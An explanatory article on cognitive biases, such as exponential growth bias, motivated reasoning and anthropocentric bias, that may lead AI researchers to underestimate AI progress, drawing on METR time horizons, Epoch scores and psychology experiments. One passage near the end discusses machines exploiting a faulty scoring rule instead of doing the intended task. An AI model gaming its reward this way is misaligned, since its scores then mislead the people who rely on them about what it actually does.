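# Cognitive biases that may lead AI researchers to underestimate the pace of progress

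## What counts as underestimating AI progress, and what counts as a bias

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) regularly forecast progress in their own field. They answer surveys about when machines will match human workers, they enter tournaments with questions on next year's test results, and some publish predictions under their own names. In a number of cases, AI systems did what was forecast earlier than the forecaster expected. One proposed explanation is cognitive bias, a tendency to err in one direction because of how people judge rather than by chance. Several known biases would lead a person to expect too little of a technology that improves quickly.

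That explanation claims both that the forecasts were too low and that a bias made them too low, and the two claims need separate evidence. The first can be checked against the record, at least where the forecaster wrote down something definite. The second is about causes, and a wrong forecast isn't enough to establish it. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives rain a 20% chance, it will still rain on about one such day in five, so rain on one of those days doesn't show that she is biased.

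### What a forecaster can get wrong

A researcher may underestimate what AI systems can do today. The usual evidence is a system's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. The score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to get a system to show what it can do. Someone who tries a system once with a careless prompt may therefore underestimate it.

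The choice of tasks matters at least as much. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. On METR's software tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about four hours in early 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares such measurements with data from inside two AI companies and finds 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. (The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.) Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on the working time of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may do the same job up to ten times faster. So a researcher who thinks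 AI can handle 15 minutes of work and one who thinks it can handle half a day's may both be right about different tasks, and saying that either underestimates present ability means little without specifying the tasks.

Speed is a separate matter, and so is the date at which some distant milestone will arrive. A much-used milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the surveys by the research project AI Impacts define as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A simple model connects the date to the other quantities. Let *h* be today's time horizon, *H* the horizon that the milestone requires, and *d* the number of months in which horizons double. Then

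months to the milestone = *d* × log₂(*H* / *h*)

If the present horizon is 5 hours and the milestone is 160 hours, about a month of work, the horizon must double five times. That takes 35 months with a doubling time of seven months, and 20 months with a doubling time of four months. A forecaster who wrongly puts today's horizon at 2.5 hours adds one doubling to the wait, however distant the milestone. A forecaster with the wrong doubling time makes an error that grows with the number of doublings needed. A forecaster who believes the milestone requires 1,280 hours adds three doublings, even if they are right about present systems and their rate of improvement. The model is crude, since doubling times change and nobody knows what horizon HLMI would need, but it shows why a date alone reveals little about where the forecaster went wrong.

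### How fast measured capability has moved

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. Epoch fits a statistical model to the test results to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. ECI scores can therefore be compared even between AI models that were never run on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

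The first five rows below come from a table in the early September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's trend estimate. The last two scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), published on 11 November in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
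| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | not given |

In the year after GPT-4, the best score hardly rose. A researcher who extrapolated from the scores in early 2024 would have forecast very little progress and been badly wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates that progress became 90% faster. In September of that year, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

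Even the steeper line has recently been too low. Extending it at fourteen points a year from Claude Fable 5's score in June gives about 168 by early November, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, roughly five months ahead of the line. Epoch changed its scoring method between the two editions, but Bogaart and colleagues report that this moved stronger models' scores by only about one point on average. They also warn that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. Extrapolating a line involves neither wishful thinking nor difficulty picturing growth, so this miss wasn't caused by either, and the same will be true of some other low forecasts.

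Time horizons have grown quickly too. In its original data, METR (2026) found that they doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year would imply a doubling about every four months. These numbers are less certain than they look, because when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured human working times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

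The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for the systems than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who failed to foresee the first increase underestimated progress by less than the factor of ten suggests.

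More recently, the pace of AI progress has increased more than some researchers expected. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimated speedup on Anthropic's own index was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR judged overall that it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI) that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this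 year.

If so, people who study this for a living underestimated the pace. But the top of Greenblatt's range touches the bottom of METR's. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Outsiders can't do much to settle the question because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

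### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are easiest to check when they include probabilities. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 post by a METR employee, reviews one made on 14 January of that year. The longest 50% time horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours. Extrapolating past growth gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. The forecaster raised this to a median of 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with about a 20% chance of a result below 15 hours and about a 20% chance of one above 40. About three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and the forecaster soon called the prediction much too conservative.

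Suppose the year does end above 40 hours. The forecaster gave that result a one-in-five chance, and even a good forecaster should see results they rated that way happen one time in five. Many forecasts are needed to judge whether the stated chances were any good. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% should occur.

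The Brier score measures this as the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If four of the ten events happen instead of one, the forecaster's mean score is 0.33, worse than that of the person who knows nothing. If the events were independent and each really had a 10% chance, four or more would happen only about one time in eighty, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But the Brier score does not show which way the forecaster erred, because squaring removes the sign. A 10% forecast of an event that happens and a 90% forecast of an event that doesn't both score 0.81. To detect underestimation, one has to make sure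 beforehand that "yes" means more progress on every question, then subtract the average forecast (0.1) from the share of events that happened (0.4).

### When a low forecast counts as a biased one

That calculation depends heavily on the events being independent. Ten independent events with a 10% chance each will all happen once in ten billion tries. If either all ten happen or none do, they will all happen once in ten tries. Questions about AI are much closer to the second case. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, science and programming within the same few months, so a forecaster who didn't anticipate them would have guessed too low in all three. Thirty missed benchmark forecasts from 2025 may therefore provide little more information than one. Evidence for a bias has to come from errors in the same direction that span different years and kinds of question and have different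 causes.

If a forecast was too low because of a breakthrough that nobody could have foreseen, it was still reasonable when it was made. But this defence becomes weaker each time it is used. Sensible forecasters can allow for breakthroughs they can't name, so over many forecasts they should overestimate progress about as often as they underestimate it. People who repeatedly underestimate it are failing to allow for such breakthroughs, which would itself be a bias.

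A forecast may also miss because of how the question was worded. A forecaster asked about "human-level AI" has to guess what would count, and the organiser who later decides whether it has arrived may interpret the term differently. Even with a careful question about time horizons, the answer depends on which tasks METR includes, as METR acknowledges.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to make it their career, which biases surveys of AI researchers towards early dates. In a collection of public predictions, the median person working on artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across the board) expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that speciality. AI Impacts concedes that this may be because the specialists know more. Since this kind of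 selection would make forecasts too early, it can't be the cause if researchers' forecasts turn out to be too late, though it may have hidden part of the error. Other kinds of selection could make forecasts later, for instance if the people building the most advanced systems are too busy to fill in questionnaires.

Hindsight is probably the hardest of these to avoid. People like to retell failed predictions that machines would never do something, but they rarely collect the dull predictions that came true. The January forecast is better evidence because its figures were recorded in advance, but the post singles out software engineering from a wider set of predictions because that part looked wrong. A fair test would choose its questions before anyone knew the answers and then count all of them.

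Supposing that the errors survive all this, a bias still needs a mechanism, and experimenters need to have shown it in people like those who made the forecasts. Undergraduates who misjudge a growth curve do not prove that machine-learning researchers do, since the researchers look at such curves every week. Nor is it enough for the bias to point the right way. Psychology has names for errors in every direction, and some entry in the catalogue will fit any mistake after the fact. The useful candidates make further predictions:

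- Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor per period, should produce larger errors the further ahead people forecast.
- Motivated reasoning, judging evidence in the direction of what one wants to be true, should be worst in those with most to lose from fast progress.
- Anthropocentric bias, judging a machine's abilities by how closely it resembles humans, should be worst where a machine succeeds by unhuman means.
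- A framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by the wording or format of a question, should appear when researchers put the same question in two ways.

Classic findings on bias deserve some suspicion, because many of the experiments failed to replicate. Others have held up better. Bornstein (1989) reviewed 208 experiments and judged the mere-exposure effect, a growing fondness for whatever one sees often, to be robust. Presson and Benassi (1996) pooled 53 experiments on the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over events. Both biases matter more for AI's risks than for its pace, because they might lead developers to trust a system because they work with it daily, or to overestimate their control over it. Optimism bias, the belief that misfortune is more likely to strike other people, and escalation of commitment, the habit of pressing on with a failing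 plan, also matter more for risk. Software teams seem especially prone to the latter. None of these biases implies that a researcher will forecast a milestone later than it arrives. Scope insensitivity comes closest. In studies of how people value public goods, intuitive judgements barely respond to differences of an order of magnitude. Someone with the same insensitivity might well treat a tenfold and a hundredfold improvement as much the same, though the studies did not test technology forecasts.

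## Laboratory experiments on growth and wishful thinking

*Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2012) traces research on exponential growth bias back to Wagenaar and Sagaria, who published the first experiment on it in 1975. Their subjects saw pollution figures for 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and estimated the figure for 1979. Each number is roughly 2.72 times the one before, so the series would reach about 22,000 by 1979. Nine in ten subjects gave an estimate of less than half that.

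Wagenaar and Sagaria described such answers with a formula. If a quantity grows at rate *i* per period, people perceive its growth over *t* periods as

*α*(1 + *i*)^(*βt*)

An unbiased person has *α* = *β* = 1. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a follow-up from 1978, *α* was about 1 and *β* typically below 0.2. The economists Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, dropped *α*. In their version, people perceive the growth as

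(1 + *i*)^((1 − *θ*)*t*)

and *θ* = 0 means no bias. They found that households with a stronger bias borrow more and save less, so the error isn't confined to quiz questions.

Suppose the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months. In two years it doubles six times and grows 64-fold. Someone with *θ* = 0.5 perceives only three of those doublings, or 8-fold growth. Someone who instead adds the original horizon again every four months arrives at 7-fold growth. Someone with *θ* = 0.8, which corresponds to *β* = 0.2, perceives the horizon as only slightly more than doubling.

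Levy and Tasoff object that this formula makes a biased person wrong even about the first period. Told that the horizon doubles in four months, someone with *θ* = 0.5 would expect growth of only 41% after four months. The formula also has no room for people who ignore compounding altogether, and about a third of their own subjects did. In their alternative, people let a share *a* of the growth rate compound and add the rest in equal steps, so that they perceive growth as

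(1 + *ai*)^*t* + (1 − *a*)*it*

Here *a* = 1 means growth is perceived correctly, and *a* = 0 means it is perceived as a straight line. In the time-horizon example, *a* = 0 gives 7-fold growth and *a* = 0.5 gives about 14-fold. Jones (1984) argued in *Perception of inflation* that people perceive growth as polynomial instead. Someone who continues 1, 2, 4 as a quadratic gets 22 after six steps. The formulas differ on the shape of the error, but all put perceived growth far below 64-fold.

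Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers and let them use calculators or ask friends, but 96% still underestimated compound growth to some degree. More educated participants did no better, and showing participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant rate didn't help. In a separate laboratory experiment, subjects' errors cost them $13.94 on average, but they would pay only $5.76 for the correct answer, so they evidently didn't know how wrong they were.

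### A flawed classic and some better evidence

Researchers have cited the 1975 experiment at least 320 times, many of them after Covid-19 made exponential growth an everyday topic. A review written during the pandemic judged it seriously flawed. Part of the problem is that Wagenaar and Sagaria rounded their figures, so the first two values, 3 and 7, imply a growth factor of 2.33 instead of 2.72. Someone who compounded that factor perfectly from 148 would answer about 10,200 for 1979, and would count among the nine in ten who had supposedly failed to grasp exponential growth. Over five years, a small error in reading the growth rate produces a large error in the answer, even for someone who understands compounding.

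Later evidence independent of that series comes from *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In March 2020, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as if they had drawn a straight line through the curve, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

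That same month, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, questioned 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities. Half of them read that a country had 974 infections, growing by 26% a day, and estimated the number after 30 days. The correct answer was about a million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the answers were too low. The other half, who read the same growth described as doubling every three days, did much better. Yet 83% of the first group, when asked how most other participants had answered, said too low, so knowing about the bias evidently doesn't prevent it.

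Schonger and Sele also asked how many infections the country would avoid if growth slowed from 26% to 9% a day. The students' answers were further off than their errors on the growth questions would suggest. People could have the same difficulty when AI progress speeds up. Over two years, a doubling time of seven months produces 11-fold growth and one of four months produces 64-fold growth, a gap few people would guess from the two doubling times.

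### Meikle's experiments on AI

None of these experiments concerned AI. In his doctoral dissertation in business administration, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) set out to test whether exponential growth bias and motivated reasoning lead people to expect too little of AI. He ran six studies with Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 10 to 30 cents.

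In Study 1, conducted in September 2017, 213 people estimated the year in which computers would manage, or had already managed, each of 12 tasks. Meikle judged that computers had already done four of them, but the median answer was 2020 for beating a human at matching images, beating a professional at poker and checking legal documents for errors, and 2030 for identifying types of cancer. Between 5% and 15% of participants thought computers would never do these four tasks.

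These people did underestimate AI, but the study doesn't show why. A program called Libratus had beaten four poker professionals earlier that year, and anyone who had missed the news would have answered much the same way even if they understood growth curves. The cancer example is also debatable. The dissertation's source for it is a television report on IBM's Watson, which suggested the same treatments as doctors in 99% of 1,000 cases. Suggesting a treatment is a different task from identifying a cancer, so 2030 may have been a more reasonable answer than it looks.

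In Study 2, Meikle expected the public to give later dates for AI milestones than AI experts had given in two earlier surveys, but his 388 participants gave earlier ones. The public's median date for a 50% chance that machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person was 2040, and the experts' was 2045. For a 90% chance, the public's median was 2055 and the experts' was 2075. The public's median for a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test was 2030, ten years before the experts'. Passing meant that a questioner failed to tell the machine from a person in an hour of typed conversation.

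The experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and the public in 2017, so progress in the meantime may account for part of the difference. Still, if trouble with exponential growth were the main reason for late dates, one would expect people with less mathematical training to give later ones. Meikle suggests that experts may dwell on obstacles because they know them so well, which is a different bias that his studies didn't test. He adds that experts might equally be too optimistic about problems they are working on.

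In Study 3, 455 people each imagined a dollar in a bank account that grew at one of six annual rates, and estimated the balance after 20 and after 40 years without calculating. The table gives the share of answers that were too low.

| Growth per year | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.0% | 79.2% |
| 25% | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| 50% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 250% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
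| 500% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

At 50% a year, a dollar becomes $3,325 in 20 years. The median error was $3,285, so a typical answer was about $40, which corresponds to a *θ* of roughly 0.55. Meikle concludes that people become less accurate as growth gets faster and the period longer. He measures error in dollars, which exaggerates the effect because an answer that is half the correct one misses by more dollars when the correct answer is larger. The shares in the table don't have that problem, and at the two lowest rates they do rise with the length of the period. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by about 230% a year, and at that rate nearly everyone in this study would have guessed too low.

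The remaining studies looked for motivated reasoning. In Study 4, 802 people chose how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied for 50 years ahead. If someone had said that humans were a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year, their answers implied that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Another group answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

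On a scale from 1 to 7, people agreed less with the implication when it concerned humans (4.29) than when it concerned chimpanzees (4.54). The difference accounts for about 1% of the variation in the answers, or 3% among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so people on average leaned slightly towards accepting, rather than rejecting, that computers would overtake humans. Meikle acknowledges that some may also have doubted that one number can compare a person's intelligence with a computer's.

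In Study 5, 639 people rated their agreement with four predictions in a neutral, pleasant or unpleasant version. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the neutral versions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. The drop for the unpleasant versions is a larger effect, but the wording may have produced some of it. One prediction was that only self-driving cars would be on the road by 2040. The pleasant version added that people could sleep or watch films on the way, which follows almost automatically from the prediction. The unpleasant version added that humans would no longer be permitted to drive. Someone could rate that version lower because they doubt such a law will pass, not because of wishful thinking about the technology.

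Study 6 tested whether the two biases make each other worse. Its 909 participants read that computers would help humans in their jobs, or replace them, at one of three rates of growth. They agreed more with the pleasant outcome (4.09) than with the unpleasant one (3.48), and more with slow growth than with the fastest. But the effect of unpleasantness wasn't reliably greater when growth was faster, so the main prediction failed. The preference for slow growth is also ambiguous, because people might reasonably find it easier to believe that computers will take over essentially all jobs by 4516, as in the slow version, than by 2055, as in the fastest.

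Studies 4 to 6 measured agreement with statements about the distant future, so nobody can yet tell whether the people who disagreed were wrong. The results are evidence that people believe a statement a little less when it is unpleasant, but not that they believe it less than the facts warrant.

In 2024, Meikle and Bryan Bonner published two further experiments in *Unaware and Unaccepting*. According to University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, the experiments involved several hundred Americans, and people resisted the unwelcome consequences of growth rates they had predicted themselves, much as in Study 4. One question asked participants to imagine AI equal to human intelligence in 20 years and to rate how positive they felt about it. Their answers reflect their attitude to such a future and are little evidence of when they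 expect it.

The press release also misstates the value of a penny doubled 64 times as more than 184 billion dollars. The correct sum is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. The error was probably a mix-up in the name of a large number, but few readers would notice it, since they can't check numbers that large by intuition.

### From the public to AI researchers

All of these participants were consumers, students or members of the public. Schonger and Sele excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering, the people most like AI researchers. Evidence on whether mathematical training reduces the bias is mixed. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, cites studies that found the bias even in people with advanced mathematical education. But in an experiment with 521 people who extended trends on scatterplots, those who knew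 more mathematics underestimated growth less.

AI researchers also tend to see trends plotted on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor and steady exponential growth forms a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people forecast how epidemics would continue. Their forecasts were much too low on ordinary axes but nearly correct on logarithmic ones. *Is my visualization better than yours?* reports that people underestimated growth on an ordinary axis and overestimated it on a logarithmic one. If researchers also overestimate growth on logarithmic axes, their charts might make their forecasts too high.

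Meikle forbade calculation in Study 3, but he concedes that people forecasting technology can calculate. Levy and Tasoff's subjects could have calculated too, and most still got the answers wrong, but they had no trend line in front of them and only a little money at stake. The METR employee's forecast of January 2026 started from such a calculation, so misjudged compound growth can't explain why it soon looked too low.

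Exponential growth bias could still affect researchers' forecasts where no chart exists. A researcher asked when AI will be able to run a research project has to guess how far current systems are from doing so and how quickly that gap will close, and may well do both by intuition. Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask for dates of this kind, so the bias could plausibly explain some of the late answers, though it is a poor explanation for errors in extending a published trend. A direct test would have the same researchers estimate exponential growth and predict dates for AI achievements, then check whether those who misjudge the growth also give the latest dates. Meikle's experiments didn't do this even with the public, since one group estimated the bank balances and another dated AI's achievements.

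Motivated reasoning is harder to apply to researchers because their wishes conflict. Researchers who fear losing their jobs to AI, or who worry about its dangers, have a reason to hope for slow progress. Those who own shares in an AI company, or who want to see the work succeed, have a reason to hope for fast progress. Meikle's small effects came from people who had little reason to want the unpleasant outcome, so they don't show which wish is stronger among people who build the technology.

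### Whether the growth stays exponential

Laboratory experiments have a correct answer because the experimenter fixes the growth rate, which nobody has done for AI. Schonger and Sele note that most real exponential processes run up against some limit, so a logistic curve may fit the long run better. This S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, then bends at an inflection point and levels off. If AI progress follows one, a person who always underestimates exponential growth might make better forecasts than one who calculates it correctly.

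METR's case for exponential growth has two steps. For each AI system, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the 50% time horizon *h*. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date *d*:

log *h* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*d*

A straight line in the logarithm means exponential growth with a doubling time of (log 2)/*β*₁, which METR calculated to be about seven months. The line accounts for 98% of the variation in log horizons among the leading systems. METR also tried an S-curve, but its inflection point lay far in the future.

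Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dispute this. They took METR's results for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

*h* = *γσ*(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂), where *σ*(*x*) = e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*)

Here *γ* is the ceiling, and the inflection comes when *h* reaches half of it. They dated the inflection to 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

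That comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues admit. They chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Under Ge and colleagues' method, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5, even though it would be a huge error for GPT-2. The newest systems, which have the longest horizons, therefore largely determine the curve, and a few months of roughly steady gains among them are enough to suggest a bend. On the logarithmic scale, the early systems count just as much, and they support the straight line. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, and 15 systems were too few to hold any back for testing either curve on data it hadn't been fitted to.

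Ge and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, in which they model ability as a product of separate technologies that each follow their own S-curve. While several are improving at once, the product grows exponentially. As each one levels off, the growth rate drops, and after the last inflection the product levels off too. They fitted a version with two technologies, the base model and the training that enables it to reason. They estimated the inflection at November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until early July 2026 and then flattens.

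On this account, it takes a new technology to restore fast growth. This partly fits the history, since progress did speed up around the arrival of reasoning models. But the forecast then depends on whether another breakthrough of that size will come, which Ge and colleagues say their data can't settle. They present levelling off as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have refuted METR.

A simple S-curve with its inflection in June 2025 would level off at twice the height it had reached that month. The longest time horizon METR had measured by mid-January 2026 was five hours. Even if the best system had already reached five hours in June, the ceiling would be only ten. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that in February 2026, with an estimated 12 hours. Estimates of such long horizons are rough, but this one is evidence against a plateau.

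Results since the summer also count against the version with two technologies, although they are measured on a different scale. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 11.5 points between June and November 2026. By Naam's rule of thumb, that is more than two doublings of the 80% time horizon during months when growth should have been flattening. Supporters of the S-curve could answer that a new technology has arrived, perhaps the use of AI in AI research, which METR credits with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. They may be right, but a theory that can attribute any continued growth to a new breakthrough gives little guidance about when growth will stop. A researcher who read a growth chart with some care in early 2026 and relied on either curve would still have expected too little progress by the end of the year.

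## Judging machines by human standards

A forecast of AI progress depends on its starting point, so a researcher who underrates today's systems will forecast too little even if they understand the growth perfectly. Anthropocentric bias, which leads people to mark machines down for being unlike humans, could cause researchers to underrate these systems.

Underestimating current AI capabilities delays a forecast only modestly by itself. If time horizons double every four months, a researcher who underestimates today's horizon by a factor of eight will predict a milestone only a year too late. To be decades late, the researcher would need a stronger belief, such as that the machines' methods can never reach the milestone, however much their scores improve.

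*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how people perceive, remember and judge from the standpoint of their own bodies and feelings, and understand others by imagining themselves in their place. Its main subject is anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with human qualities they lack, but the same habit of using oneself as the reference could also lead people to underestimate machines. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a person may trust it because it is polite, then call it stupid because it made a mistake no person would make.

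### Right answers by strange means

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the tendency to take any substantial departure from the human strategy as evidence that a machine's solution isn't general, even if the machine scores as well as people or better. They explain it with a comparison like this one between two programs, neither of which adds numbers the way people do. One has stored the answers to a million sums and fails on any other, so it would be fair to say that it can't really add. It would be unfair to say this of the other, which follows an unfamiliar procedure that works for all numbers. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it extends to new cases.

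A single system can also contain both memorised answers and a general procedure. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network developed a general procedure, but memorised answers interfered with it until later training removed them. Someone who tested the network after the procedure had formed but before the memorised answers were removed would have seen poor results on new sums and might have concluded that it could only memorise.

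Researchers may dismiss a machine's solution for being simple, just as they may for being strange. Training favours whatever works, so a network that can sort its training examples by one crude cue has no reason to learn anything subtler. Many image networks, for instance, relied on texture. Most classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, and critics saw a deep difference from human vision. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recounts how Geirhos and colleagues (2019) then trained networks on pictures whose textures gave no clue to the answer, and those networks classified the picture as a cat. The earlier networks' reliance on texture had come from their training pictures, not from a limit on what such networks could learn.

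People also fault machines for needing so much practice. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from more than 100 million games, whereas Lee can't have played more than 50,000. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that such comparisons undercount human practice. People take in at least ten images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets about 6,000 views of it, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner would count tens of thousands of training examples in what common sense treats as one. He calls the underlying error anthropofabulation, which means judging other minds against an inflated view of human ability.

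AlphaGo needed more data than Lee Sedol did, even counting the games he replayed in his head. He would have had to replay every game 2,000 times to match it. This difference matters when forecasting progress in fields where data are scarce, but it is no reason to doubt that AlphaGo plays Go well.

Buckner also defends machines that exploit a faulty scoring rule instead of doing the task their designers had in mind. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours on end building and dismantling statues because each one earned a little experience, and nobody concludes that they misunderstood the game. This is a decent defence of the machine's intelligence, but its score still overstates how well it does the intended task.

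### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults at intelligence tests and board games than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect perception and movement but so little time to perfect abstract reasoning that people still find it hard.

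Anyone who ranks tasks by how hard they are for humans will misjudge machines. They will overestimate a machine if they assume it can do easy tasks because it did a hard one, and underestimate it if they assume it can't do hard tasks because it failed at an easy one.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, but its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got that problem right. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results accurately and 222 people to predict those of a randomly chosen human. Both groups expected fewer correct answers on the problems that people find harder. Predictions fell half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for the human, so participants allowed for some difference, but accurate predictions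 for ChatGPT would not have fallen at all.

Participants also lowered their estimates more when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. That makes sense when judging a human. Suppose a strong student gets an easy problem wrong 1% of the time and a weak student 20% of the time. If a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be either, one such mistake should reduce the chance that the pupil is strong from 50% to about 5%. If the two kinds of student fail a hard problem 50% and 90% of the time, a mistake on that problem should reduce the chance only to about 36%. But if a machine's errors are unrelated to human difficulty, its mistakes on easy problems deserve no extra weight.

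In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. These answers were all equally useless, but some were closer to the question than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more human mistake than a recommendation for baby food. The stranger mistakes reduced parents' confidence in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the more human ones did, although most of Dewey's answers are very useful. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey, which is about 6 people and 15, so the difference in use is weak evidence.

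The same habit can make people expect too much of AI. In another of the experiments, 117 participants assigned mathematics problems to humans or to an AI that outperformed humans only on problems people find hard. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% ended up using it for every problem, compared with 15% when it appeared as a "black box". For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 judgements from online participants about what one AI answer implies about the next. They found that short interactions leave people overconfident about the largest models when mistakes have serious consequences. Projecting human difficulty onto machines evidently makes expectations less accurate, but not consistently too high or too low.

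### Failures unrelated to the ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a creature knows or can work out, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when researchers show them an object floating without support, they stare at it longer, as if surprised. They have some grasp of gravity but poor control of their hands.

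Firestone argues that comparisons with machines need the same care. Testers can apply human limits to the machine, apply the machine's limits to people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. One image network had to pick from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why it labelled a meaningless pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle". Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images of this kind with a few labels to choose from, and the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

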